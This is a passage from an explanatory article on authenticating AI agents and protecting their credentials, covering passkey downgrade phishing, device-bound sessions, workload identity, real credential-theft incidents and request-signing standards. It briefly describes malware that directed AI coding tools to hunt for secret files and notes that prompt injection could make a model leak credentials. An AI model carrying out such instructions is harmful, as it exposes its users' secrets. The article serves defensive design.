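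The team then tested whether people would fall for a downgrade, an attack that steers the victim from the strong login method to the weak one. In late 2019 they recruited 51 people in Zürich and Ottawa and asked each to play a new employee at a technology company. Each participant received a laptop, a phone, a security key and a sheet of company rules that warned about phishing, then worked through a week's emails. Four of the 15 emails linked to a fake Google login page.

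The fake page asked for the password and then for the security key. When the participant touched the key, the page ignored the result and asked for a code from the phone. A real attacker would have used the password and code to log in to Google. The researchers expected people to see the code as a third layer of security. The phrase "extra step", which is Google's own wording for that screen, helped the deception.

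The researchers rated each participant by what they did and by whether they showed any awareness of phishing in an interview afterwards.

| Aware of phishing | Entered credentials | Participants | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 28 (55%) | Susceptible |
| Yes | Yes | 17 (33%) | Potentially susceptible |
| No | No | 1 (2%) | Potentially susceptible |
| Yes | No | 5 (10%) | Not susceptible |

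The test of awareness was generous, counting participants as aware if they could name one phishing email or one real warning sign, even if they had missed everything else. Ulqinaku and colleagues looked for people whom the security key had protected, but found none. The five who avoided the attack had noticed ordinary signs, such as a strange web address.

The percentages may not carry over to real life. Participants were protecting a fictional person's account, most were young, and many were probably using a security key for the first time. The keys in the study were also a second step after a password, whereas a passkey can replace the password. But even a user who has always logged in with a passkey is safe from this attack only if the site doesn't also accept a password or code.

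Criminals have since taken up the idea. Goodin (2025), in *Phishers have found a way to downgrade—not bypass—FIDO MFA*, concluded that an attack the security company Expel had found in use was a downgrade, not the bypass of FIDO that Expel had described. CyberInsider's *New downgrade attack threatens security of FIDO passkeys* covers a similar method from researchers at Proofpoint, who adapted an existing phishing kit to push users away from their passkeys but had not seen the method used in a real campaign. IOActive (2026) described a relay that edits the real site's pages as they pass through to hide the FIDO option, even from users who have registered a key.

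Attackers can also exploit the process of adding a new key. Of the ten services in the browser-extension study, four let a logged-in user add a second security key without another check, and five asked only for a password. The tenth, Twitter, allowed only one key per account. Six sent no notification afterwards. An attacker who controls a session for a minute could therefore add a key and gain permanent access. The researchers recommend that services ask for an existing key before accepting a new one.

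An agent has no physical key to lose, so a service has less reason to offer it a fallback way to log in. A service is more likely to err by introducing signatures for agents while still accepting the old bearer tokens, which an attacker will then use.

### After the login

Once Ana has logged in, her passkey is no longer used. The server gives her browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request so that she doesn't have to log in again. The cookie is normally a bearer token, so an attacker who steals it doesn't need to defeat the passkey and can "simply replay the cookie" (Helme, 2026, *Device Bound Session Credentials*).

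Attackers usually steal cookies with malware that copies them from the victim's computer. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger of Google write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that software alone can't reliably prevent this on any operating system, because the malware can read the same files and memory as the browser. The stolen cookies keep working even after the malware is removed, according to Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions*.

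The W3C draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) describes DBSC, Google's defense against stolen session cookies. After a login, the server asks the browser to bind the session. The browser generates a new key pair, ideally in a security chip that won't release the private key, and sends the server the public key. The server then issues short-lived cookies. When one expires, the browser delays the next request, proves that it still has the private key, and receives a new cookie. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it without the private key.

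DBSC has the same aim as Token Binding but avoids its main practical problem. Calif's *A history of device bound cookies* explains that DBSC works through ordinary web requests instead of the encrypted connection, so it still works when a proxy ends that connection before it reaches the server. The chip also has to sign only when a cookie needs renewing, so a slow chip matters less. In exchange, DBSC gives up the protection against relays that a true channel binding offers. It shows that the session is still on the device where it began, but a relay like the one at linear.app begins the session on the attacker's device.

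W3C considered extending WebAuthn to cover session keys but decided against it. Passkeys last a long time and need a deliberate act by the user, whereas a session key has to sign silently in the background and last only as long as the session. An agent also needs to sign silently if it is to work while Ana is asleep.

According to the draft, DBSC doesn't stop malware that is still on the device from using the session there, because any program running as the user can probably ask the chip to sign. It also doesn't stop malware that is present when the session begins from binding the session to a key the attacker controls. DBSC still helps because the attacker has to stay on the victim's machine, where security software is more likely to detect the attack.

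DBSC became publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows in April 2026. In May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that it was on by default for company and personal Google accounts in Chrome on Windows, and that administrators could not turn it off. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* describes a slower rollout on Macs, starting with Chrome 147. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft for protected sessions but give no figure.

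Few other companies use DBSC yet. Report URI, a web security service, has offered it at every login since 1 September. *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* (2026) reports that 67.7% of active sessions are bound to a device, although Report URI's customers are mostly security professionals and developers, whose browsers are unlikely to be typical. The web-hosting company Vercel began its own rollout in November. Its chief technology officer said that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported DBSC (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*). In other browsers, the session falls back to an ordinary cookie, which a thief can still replay. Vercel is also working on a related technique for its command-line tool, which sends requests without a browser.

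The access token that Ana's runtime attaches to each tool call has the same weakness as an ordinary session cookie, no matter how strong the login that produced it was.

### Being in the same room

The last condition concerns logins that involve two devices. Ana may want to log in to rail.example on a library computer using the passkey on her phone. The computer shows a QR code, she scans it with the phone and approves the login, and the phone sends the signature to the computer's browser over the internet.

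Suppose an impostor starts this kind of login on its own computer, copies the QR code and shows it to Ana on a fake page. When she scans it and approves, her phone signs the login for the impostor's browser. That browser really is at rail.example, so it reports the correct origin and the signature is valid. Name binding can't prevent this, because the impostor relays the QR code from its browser to Ana's phone before the name check begins.

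The defence is to require the two devices to be close together. W3C calls this connection "hybrid" because it combines data transfer with a proximity check. When Ana scans the code, her phone broadcasts a short Bluetooth message, and the computer that displayed the code must receive it before the login can continue. Bluetooth ordinarily reaches a few tens of metres at most, so an impostor's computer in another city never receives the message.

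An attacker near the victim might still take over an account protected by a passkey. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe an attack, published by Donghyun Kim and colleagues in 2025, in which the attacker stays within Bluetooth range and lures the victim to a phishing page that shows a genuine QR code. When the victim scans the code, their phone connects to the attacker's device and signs the login challenge. The attack doesn't require malware. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate its difficulty as medium, and it is hard to use against many people at once because the attacker must be nearby.

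This defence works poorly for agents. If Ana's agent runs in a data centre and asks her phone to approve a login, the two will never be within Bluetooth range. Dropping the proximity check would allow long-distance relay attacks again, unless Ana's phone had another way to verify that the request came from her own agent.

### Questions for an agent design

Each of these failures suggests a question to ask of any scheme that authenticates agents:

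1. Which software supplies the name of the service, and who can change that software or the certificates it trusts?
2. Who generated the private key, and could anyone else have a copy?
3. Which other programs can ask for a signature, and does whoever approves it know what it is for?
4. Will the service accept anything weaker for the same account, including during recovery or when someone adds a new key?
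5. After authentication, does the agent carry a token that works for whoever holds it?
6. If a person approves the request on another device, what ties that approval to their own agent?

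## Choosing who is identified and guarding the key

A passkey login has one obvious party to identify, the account owner. A request from Ana's agent to buy a train ticket involves five: the AI model that wrote the request, the running agent whose task required it, the runtime that sent it, the company that operates the runtime, and Ana. The service, rail.example, has to decide which of these to verify before it can decide which keys to accept.

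A signature shows only that someone or something in control of a private key signed a particular message. The railway can conclude more only if it knows more about the key, such as who registered it and which software can use it.

| Candidate | What a signature can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Model | At most, that certain hardware loaded a certain model file | That this model wrote this request |
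| Running agent | The same key signed earlier requests | That nobody has changed the agent's instructions since |
| Runtime | Software with access to the key sent the request | Why the model asked for it |
| Company | A key that the company answers for signed the request | Which customer wanted it, except on the company's word |
| Ana | Her device signed an approval | That the agent's later requests match what she meant |

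The model is the hardest of these to verify. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that two deployments of the same weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, have the same model-level identity even if they behave differently. Developers describe their models in published model cards, but nothing cryptographic connects a card to the model a company runs. Otsuka and colleagues mention a proposal to put a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would detect a swapped model, but it would also give Ana's agent a new identity after every routine update, and the hash would contain no information about the web page the model had just read.

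The model shouldn't hold a key in any case. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) forbids giving a language model access to the agent's credentials, because prompt injection could make the model use or disclose them. So when an agent "signs" a request, the runtime or a separate program it calls actually does the signing. Either one signs in the same way whether the request began with Ana or with hidden instructions on a stranger's website.

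Which of the others to identify depends on what the railway wants the identity for. If it needs someone to bill or sue, that has to be Ana or the company, since an agent has no legal standing. If it wants to block one misbehaving agent without cutting off the company's other customers, it has to tell running agents apart. Many services will want both, so a single request will have to identify more than one party.

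### Lending Ana's passkey

Letting the agent log in as Ana would be the least work for the railway. The agent couldn't use an ordinary passkey, because each use requires a human gesture. Ganesan (2026), who proposes a passkey-like credential for agents in *Agent Authenticator*, adds that passkeys offer no way for a program to enrol by itself. A company could get round the gesture with a software authenticator that reports a touch when there was none, but the railway's check for a user's presence would then be worthless for that account.

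Even if this worked, the railway would have no way to tell Ana from her agent. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes this as already a common problem. Services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them, so nobody can tell afterwards which of them acted. If Ana disputes a £400 ticket, the railway's records will show that she bought it.

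The agent only needs to buy one ticket, but Ana's passkey would also give it access to the rest of her account, including her saved cards and perhaps the page for adding another passkey. A deceived agent could use that page to register an attacker's key. Lending the agent her session cookie has most of the same drawbacks, and so does giving it a personal access token, a long-lived string that lets programs act with a user's permissions.

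Ana's passkey is still useful for approving the agent. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that users log in with a passkey, or something equally resistant to phishing, when they grant an agent access. The agent then authenticates with its own credential.

### One key for the company or one for each agent

Suppose AgentCo, the company that runs Ana's agent, registers a single public key with the railway and signs every customer's requests with the matching private key. This is easy to set up, and the railway knows whom to call when something goes wrong. However, the railway has to trust AgentCo to report correctly which customer is behind each request. A thief who gets the private key can act for all of AgentCo's customers, and revoking the key locks all of them out.

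Sharing a credential in this way is common. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are long random strings that work as passwords for programs. Only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right.

If each running agent has its own key, a leak exposes only one agent, and the railway can block that agent without blocking the others. But the railway has never seen the key before, so it needs evidence of whose it is. MCP at first relied heavily on dynamic client registration, in which any program can register itself with a server and receive credentials. South objects that this produces large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. A key registered this way proves that Tuesday's caller is the same as Monday's, but not that the caller works for AgentCo or acts for Ana.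 An attacker can also register as many keys as the server will accept.

The obvious remedy is for AgentCo to vouch for each agent's key. Large companies already do this for their ordinary software.

### Agents as workloads

In computing, a workload is a running program or service, and a large company may have many thousands that need to recognise one another. Kasselman and colleagues propose handling agents like workloads, in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). It began as a personal proposal, draft-klrc-aiagent-auth. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has since adopted it and continues the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The details here come from the July 2026 version.

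AIMS gives each agent exactly one identifier, in the form of a web-style address. For Ana's agent it might be:

```
spiffe://agentco.example/booking/agent-417
```

The first part of the identifier names the organisation that controls the identities, and the rest names the workload. The identifier alone proves no more than the name "my-app" in an MCP request, so the agent also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a cryptographic key. The credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agents. Such keys are bearer secrets that don't identify the agent, and companies find them hard to replace.

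The prefix "spiffe" refers to a widely used standard for identifiers of this kind. Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE, the software that usually accompanies it, issues a credential:

1. AgentCo registers the properties that a process must have to receive a given identifier, such as the system account it runs under and the hash of its container image (the package of files it starts from).
2. When the agent's process starts, it asks a SPIRE program on the same machine for an identity.
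3. That program looks up the properties of the process itself and compares them with the registered ones.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential for the identifier. Another process on the machine can't obtain it just by asking.

The agent can then use the credential to authenticate to other services, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires. AIMS allows several credential formats. Most require the agent to prove that it holds a private key, but one, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer token.

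The argument for this approach is that it already works. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo recalls an IETF meeting at which every group seemed to be inventing its own identity system for agents, including new token formats. Lombardo, who works at Amazon Web Services and helped write AIMS, concluded that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." An agent needs an identifier, a credential and permissions, just like any other service. Otsuka and colleagues report that the company Block uses the combination of standards in production. Lombardo also points to OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake, which now let customers' workloads connect without a static API key.

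In these connections, which the model handles well, a customer's software identifies itself to a company with which the customer already has an account, under rules that an administrator set up beforehand. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes how an administrator first chooses which outside issuer to trust, which properties a token must have and which OpenAI account the workload may act as. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar arrangement, in which each workload can have its own roles and audit trail. The railway does not have an existing relationship with every company whose customers might want a train.

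South's main objection is that SPIFFE and SPIRE depend on knowledge and control of the machines where the workloads run, and an outside service has neither. When agent-417 presents its credential, the railway learns that AgentCo's system accepted some process on some machine, but it still has to decide whether to trust AgentCo. A list of recognised agent companies might work for the largest ones, but it would shut out small companies and anyone who runs an agent on a laptop. Ganesan also considers workload identity a poor fit for developers' laptops, and notes that it has no way to represent the human who approved the agent.

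Otsuka and colleagues object more broadly that workload identity authenticates "the container and not the content". A trusted process can receive a valid credential and then act on a malicious instruction. This is true, but every form of login has the same limit, including Ana's passkey, which doesn't show what she will do with her account. Still, the railway can usually assume that Ana's actions reflect her own decisions, whereas an agent's actions may reflect whatever it read last. Lombardo accepts that agents are riskier than ordinary services because they choose their tools as they go, routinely cross between organisations and often exist for only seconds or minutes.

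South suggests adding the model, its version and its capabilities to the agent's identity, so a service could give riskier agents less access. But unless trustworthy hardware backs these details, they are only AgentCo's claims.

None of this seems a reason to reject workload identity. It gives each agent a separate key and lets the railway identify the company responsible for the agent. Neither a shared key nor anonymous registration can do both. The railway still needs separate evidence that Ana wanted the ticket.

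### Where to keep the key

A signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of its key, whichever party the key identifies. Ganesan sorts the options for protecting keys into four assurance levels, so a service could require level 2 for publishing software, for instance, without knowing every manufacturer's hardware. The last column below gives the likely result if malware runs on the agent's machine with the agent's permissions.

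| Level | Where the key is | What the malware can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | In ordinary software, such as a file | Copy the key and use it anywhere |
| 1 | In the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or with a cloud platform that vouches for the workload | Depends on the platform |
| 2 | In a security chip, such as a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave | Ask the chip to sign, but not copy the key |
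| 3 | In a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor's hardware that isolates the agent's code as well as its keys | Neither copy the key nor read the isolated code, but perhaps feed it misleading input |

In AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues say that hardware can improve the assurance of an agent's identity, but they don't require it. An agent could therefore follow the draft and still keep its private key in a file.

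### What tool servers actually use

Most tool servers don't do even this, because they send a secret to the service instead of signing with a key. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) of the security company Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to read each one's README file. About 88% of the servers required credentials. Some 53% relied on API keys or personal access tokens, which people rarely replace, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts.

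These are mostly the credentials that a tool server uses to authenticate to the service behind it. In Ana's case, they would be the railway tool server's password for the booking system, not the token her agent shows to the tool server.

The percentages are rough. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the results probably describe around 3,700 servers. The language model classified the credentials of 26.4% of servers as "unknown", and Skverer doubts its judgement on whether a server needs credentials. The sample also favours popular projects, and a README shows what a developer recommends, which may differ from what users do. But OAuth would remain a minority choice even if half of the unknown cases used it.

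One reason is that many services behind tool servers don't support OAuth. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that these tool servers take long-term API keys from users instead, often through a configuration file that an attacker may be able to read. Astrix released a tool that fetches the key from a secure vault when the server starts. This keeps the key out of the configuration file, but the server still receives a secret that would work for anyone who copied it.

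Many of these files end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub pages and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides had told developers to put secrets in these files. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but it could test many of the secrets directly.

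In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found to be valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked because nobody had revoked them. GitGuardian attributes this partly to fear that replacing a secret could break a running product if some part of it still uses the old one.

### Using a stolen credential elsewhere

Two series of thefts in 2025 showed what an attacker can do with credentials of this kind. Both spread through npm, the registry where JavaScript developers download code packages.

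In August 2025 an attacker obtained a publishing token for Nx, a popular set of development tools, and released malicious versions. The malware collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens from each computer that installed it, then used the victim's GitHub account to post them in a public repository with "s1ngularity" in its name. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, this exposed secrets of more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 different secrets that researchers confirmed as genuine.

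The malware also instructed AI coding tools on the victims' machines to look for interesting files. This attracted attention but added little to the damage, most of which came from simply copying tokens. About half of the victims had such a tool. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default restrictions blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Wiz found fewer than 100 different working secrets in the 20,000 files that the AI tools helped to steal.

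GitHub took down the public repositories on the morning of 27 August, after about eight hours of visibility. More than a day later, an attacker began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The attacker ran a Python script and connected through Tor, a network that hides a connection's origin. GitHub accepted the tokens, although they had come from other people's laptops and build machines. At least 480 accounts lost control of over 6,700 private repositories, some of which contained thousands more valid credentials.

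Wiz found that almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, and almost 80% on the evening of the 29th. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk. GitHub had quickly removed the published copies, but this did not disable the tokens that people had already downloaded.

Keeping the key in a security chip would probably have prevented this second phase. The malware could have used the chip to sign requests while it was running on the victim's computer, but a script on another machine a day later would have had no key to sign with.

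The second theft began in September 2025 with a worm called Shai-Hulud. The worm used any npm token it found to insert itself into the top 20 packages in the victim's account, and developers who installed one of those packages became the next victims (Krebs on Security, 2025). Wiz researchers judged that the worm was connected to the Nx theft (*Shai-Hulud*).

The Shai-Hulud worm published packages from the infected machine, so a token that worked only on that machine would still have worked for the worm. Ganesan expects the Agent Authenticator design to block this attack because credentials don't work on other machines and a person must approve each publication. Only the approval requirement would have stopped the worm's first step on each machine.

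A second wave in November 2025 posted many stolen secrets on GitHub. News reports put the total at 400,000, but IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman* explains that this was an unfiltered count of text that looked like a secret, and that Wiz found hundreds of valid credentials in it. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that Wiz found more than 60% of the npm tokens still worked in early December.

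In the leaked data, GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, with each secret appearing in about nine places on average. About 59% of the machines were automated build servers rather than personal computers. This matters for agents in data centres, which often run unattended on similar machines.

### Malware that asks for a credential

After attacks like these, many projects stopped storing publishing tokens. npm's "trusted publishing" applies workload identity to build servers. The job that builds a release gets a short-lived token, signed by GitHub, that identifies the project and the job, and npm accepts this token in place of a stored secret. In May 2026 an attacker used trusted publishing to release 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

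TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) describes how this happened. The attacker proposed a change to the project's code, and an automated check ran the proposed code before anyone approved it. The code planted malware in a cache of files that the project's release job also used. Some hours later a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release job and loaded the malware from the cache. The malware took a fresh token from the memory of the build process and sent its own packages directly to npm. The job's real publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed.

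npm had no reason to refuse the token it received from the attacker, because the token correctly identified TanStack's release job. The attacker had not stolen a stored npm token. TanStack notes that once a project sets up trusted publishing, any code in the job can obtain a token, and nobody reviews individual publications. Anthropic lists GitHub's tokens among the identities it accepts from workloads, so malware in a build job could presumably access a customer's Claude account in the same way.

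As with DBSC, a security chip may sign for malware running on the machine. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't attest to which process asked for the signature. The Agent Authenticator would therefore sign only for processes it had started and their descendants. This check runs in software, and someone with administrator rights can defeat it. It also wouldn't help if the malware arrived in a package the agent had installed, since the malicious process might then be a descendant of the agent.

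### What attestation adds

A service can request evidence about the software as well as the key. In a trusted execution environment, the processor hashes the code it loads and signs this hash, called a measurement, with a key from the manufacturer. A verifier compares the measurement with the expected value. In Ganesan's cloud design, the agent gets its keys only if the two match, so an attacker who modifies the agent's software image gets no keys.

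This would give the railway better evidence of what is running than AgentCo's word. But a measurement shows only that the code is the expected code. It will still match if AgentCo has approved an image that already contains a malicious package, or if an approved runtime reads a hostile web page.

Something similar has already happened with software packages. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, examined a later worm whose infected packages came with valid records of where and how they were built. The records were correct because the packages did come from the projects' own build systems, which the attacker had hijacked.

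Attested hardware could let services track the machine, much as a passkey device can be tracked if it has a unique attestation key. Ganesan suggests sending services only the assurance level, but considers this a partial solution.

### Copies of the same agent

Unlike a person, an agent can exist in many copies, and AgentCo may start a hundred of them in a minute. If the private key is part of the container image, every copy has it, and a service can't tell AgentCo's copies from one started by someone who stole the image.

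Ganesan adopts the passkey's signature counter, but makes the service revoke the key if the count fails to rise. The method assumes that each key has a single user. If two legitimate copies of Ana's agent shared a key but kept separate counts, the service would soon revoke the key by mistake.

Each copy therefore needs its own key, which is practical only if software can issue keys without human help. Ganesan applies the same rule when an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud. The cloud version gets a new credential, and the old key stays on the laptop. AIMS can supply the credentials automatically, but AgentCo still has to decide whether a second copy of agent-417 is the same agent or a new one. If both copies use one identifier, the railway's records may not show which one bought the ticket.

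### Revocation

A company can revoke a stolen credential only if it knows the credential exists. The malicious TanStack packages reached build servers at Grafana Labs, a software company, on the evening of 11 May 2026. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one. Sixty hours after the first infection, an attacker used the missed credential to alter code, and later that day began copying all of the company's repositories. Grafana Labs then received a ransom demand and refused to pay. The investigation found no access to customers' production systems. The company moved its repositories to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before returning the repositories to normal use.

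Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly because they reduce the need for revocation. A credential that AgentCo forgets about will expire on its own. But AgentCo still has to tell its own system to stop renewing a compromised agent's credentials, or the agent will receive the next one. South therefore wants companies to delete a decommissioned agent's identity and pass the deletion on to every connected service, as well as cancelling the agent's current credentials.

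How short a credential's lifetime should be depends on how fast attackers work. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to the attacker at Grafana Labs, and to whoever exposed the private repositories after the Nx theft. A one-hour limit would have made no difference at TanStack, where the first malicious packages appeared about five minutes after the release job began.

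## Signing each request

Ana's passkey signs once, when she logs in. Her agent might then make 40 calls to compare trains, hold a seat and pay, each with a bearer token that a thief could reuse. Signing every call with the passkey would need 40 touches, but the runtime can sign with its own key without a touch. Four designs let a service demand proof that the caller holds the key. They differ mainly in how much of the request the proof covers and how the server checks that the proof is new.

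### A proof next to the token

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, defined an extension of OAuth that ties an access token to a key pair. It works in four steps:

1. The runtime generates a key pair. When it asks the authorization server for Ana's token, it includes a proof signed with the private key.
2. The authorization server puts a hash of the public key into the token, or keeps the hash where the tool server can look it up.
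3. For every tool call, the runtime signs a new proof and sends it in a header next to the token.
4. The tool server verifies the proof with the public key inside it, and checks that this key matches the hash that came with the token.

The proof is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed piece of text made up of named fields. For one of Ana's calls, with long values shortened, the runtime signs:

```
{"typ":"dpop+jwt","alg":"ES256","jwk":{ the runtime's public key }}
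{"jti":"kP3v9...","htm":"POST","htu":"https://tools.rail.example/mcp",
 "iat":1796464800,"ath":"Zq81c..."}
```

The first part gives the type of token, the signature algorithm and the public key. The other fields describe the request:

| Field | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| htm | The request method, such as GET or POST | Turning a request to read something into a request to change it |
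| htu | The address, without the query string | Using the proof at another address |
| iat | The time of signing | Using the proof long afterwards |
| jti | An identifier unique to this proof | Sending the proof twice, if the server remembers identifiers |
| ath | A hash of the access token | Pairing the proof with a different token |
| nonce | A value from the server, if it has sent one | Preparing proofs in advance |

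The hash of the token matters if a company like AgentCo uses one key for two customers' tokens. Without the hash, an attacker who captured a proof made for one customer could present it with the other customer's token.

The query string, the body and all other headers are unsigned. Fett and colleagues kept the list of signed parts short because web software often reformats requests along the way, which would make it hard to ensure that the signer and the server use exactly the same text. They rely on the encrypted connection to protect the rest, which is enough against someone on the network but not against a dishonest gateway that decrypts the traffic.

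An MCP server normally receives every tool call as a POST to the same address, with the tool's name and arguments in the unsigned body. A proof made for "find a train" therefore has the same method and address as one made for "buy a ticket", and whoever controls the gateway could replace one call with the other. DPoP allows extra fields in the proof, so the railway could require a hash of the body, but the runtime would need to be set up to include it.

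DPoP doesn't identify the caller either, because the runtime may have just generated its key without registering whose it is. The proof shows only that the caller holds the key to which the authorization server bound the token. The railway learns from the token whose permission the caller has.

A tool server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a DPoP token as an ordinary bearer token. This helps a company upgrade its servers one at a time, but until it finishes, a thief can use a stolen token on any server that doesn't check for a proof. A server that supports both kinds of token must therefore reject a DPoP token that arrives as a bearer token.

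### A certificate on the connection

In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues tie the token to the encrypted connection instead. On an ordinary web connection, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client presents one too, and signs part of the opening handshake to prove that it holds the matching private key. The authorization server puts a hash of the client's certificate into the access token. When the runtime connects to the tool server, the server compares this hash with that of the certificate on the current connection and rejects the call if they differ.

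The runtime signs once per connection, not once per request, and the encryption then protects everything it sends, including the query string, headers and body. Each handshake uses new random values, so a signature from an earlier connection can't be reused. An attacker who finds one of Ana's requests in a log can't resend it, because opening a new connection requires the private key. NIST ranks this type of protection above name binding.

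The runtime can issue the certificate itself instead of getting one from a recognised authority, because the tool server only compares hashes. However, the tool server has to request the certificate during the handshake, before it has seen any token, so it can't decide call by call whether to require one. Campbell and colleagues therefore expect most operators to require certificates for everything on a server, or to give clients that use certificates a separate host name or port.

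Two further limits affect agents more than most clients. A token works only with the certificate it was issued for, so each new certificate makes the old tokens useless. If AgentCo replaces its agents' certificates every hour, as a short-lived workload identity might require, the agents also need new tokens every hour. The protection also ends where the encrypted connection ends. If the connection ends at a gateway, the gateway has to identify the agent's certificate to the tool server, and Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. If the gateway simply copied the certificate into a header, an attacker who could reach the tool server directly could forge that header.

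### Signing chosen parts of a request

A signature inside the request can pass through a gateway and still be valid on the other side. The IETF's standard for HTTP Message Signatures allows the signer to choose which parts of a web request to cover. The signer writes each chosen part on its own line, adds a last line that lists them, and signs the whole text:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": rail.example
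"@path": /bookings
"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path");
                     created=1796464800;keyid="Vd0x..."
```

"@authority" is the host name, plus the port if it isn't the default. The signature can also cover the query string, a single query parameter, the full URL, and any header. The last line can also contain an expiry time and a nonce. The server builds the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it, so the check fails if any covered part has changed. The last line is also signed, which prevents an attacker from shortening the list of covered parts.

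To protect the body, the signer adds a Content-Digest header containing a hash of the body and signs that header. This works only if the server hashes the body and compares the result with the header.

Because the signer chooses which parts of a request to sign, a valid signature means little until the server checks which parts it covers. The server must also be able to verify those parts after the request passes through any gateway. If a gateway replaces the public host name with an internal one, the server needs the original name to check the signature. The IETF warns that when signatures keep failing for harmless reasons like this, operators may turn the checks off.

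### Web Bot Auth

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) applies the standard to crawlers and agents that visit websites where they have no account. The protocol is known as Web Bot Auth.

Most bots currently identify themselves by a User-Agent header, text that any other program can copy, or by their network addresses. Addresses are harder to fake, but a company that rents cloud machines uses addresses that the provider also assigns to other customers over time.

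With Web Bot Auth, AgentCo publishes its public keys in a directory at a fixed address on agentco.example. Each request names that site in its Signature-Agent header. The railway fetches the directory, finds the right key and checks the signature. It can then recognise AgentCo on later visits, even after AgentCo changes its keys, because the directory's address stays the same.

The signature must cover the host name or the complete address, the Signature-Agent entry, its creation and expiry times, a key identifier, and a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature. An agent that signs only the host name leaves the method, path, query string, body and other headers open to change. Meunier and Major recommend covering more but don't require it. A hash of the body is optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, and because the sender would have to hold each body in memory before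 sending it.

A signature's freshness depends on the two times. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and a host-only signature in one of their examples lasts just over three hours. Their August version told agents to include a random 64-byte nonce, but the September version leaves nonces to each website's policy. These defaults seem reasonable for a crawler that reads public pages, since someone who reuses its signature gains little, but they are too weak for an agent that spends money.

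Meunier and Major require servers to look up the directory's address and the key as a pair, because otherwise an attacker could impersonate another company's agent. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example and sends the railway a request that correctly names that address, so the railway stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but names agentco.example in the header. If the railway looks up keys by identifier alone, it finds the attacker's key, verifies the signature and records AgentCo as the sender. AgentCo can't detect or prevent this, because the railway never fetches AgentCo's directory.

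The directory is also the only way to withdraw a stolen key, but a website may keep using a stored copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft allows this for 24 hours, so an attacker could go on signing as AgentCo for up to a day after AgentCo removed the key.

A valid signature identifies whoever controls the directory, not the customer behind the request. Meunier and Major advise against keys that stand for one person, because every website would see the same key and could track that person. This conflicts somewhat with giving each running agent its own key, since websites could track Ana by the key of an agent that works only for her. Passkeys avoid this problem by using a different key at every site.

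Meunier works at Cloudflare, whose proxies handle traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Either the website or a proxy in front of it can check the signatures, and Cloudflare runs a public demonstration server. Developers have implemented the protocol in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. It is already in use but still unfinished, so some deployments send an older form of the Signature-Agent header. Most web requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence of bad intent, or even that the visitor is a bot.

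### When two programs sign

Ana's agent might load the railway's pages through a remote browser that another company runs. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's, to record that the browser passed on the agent's signed request.

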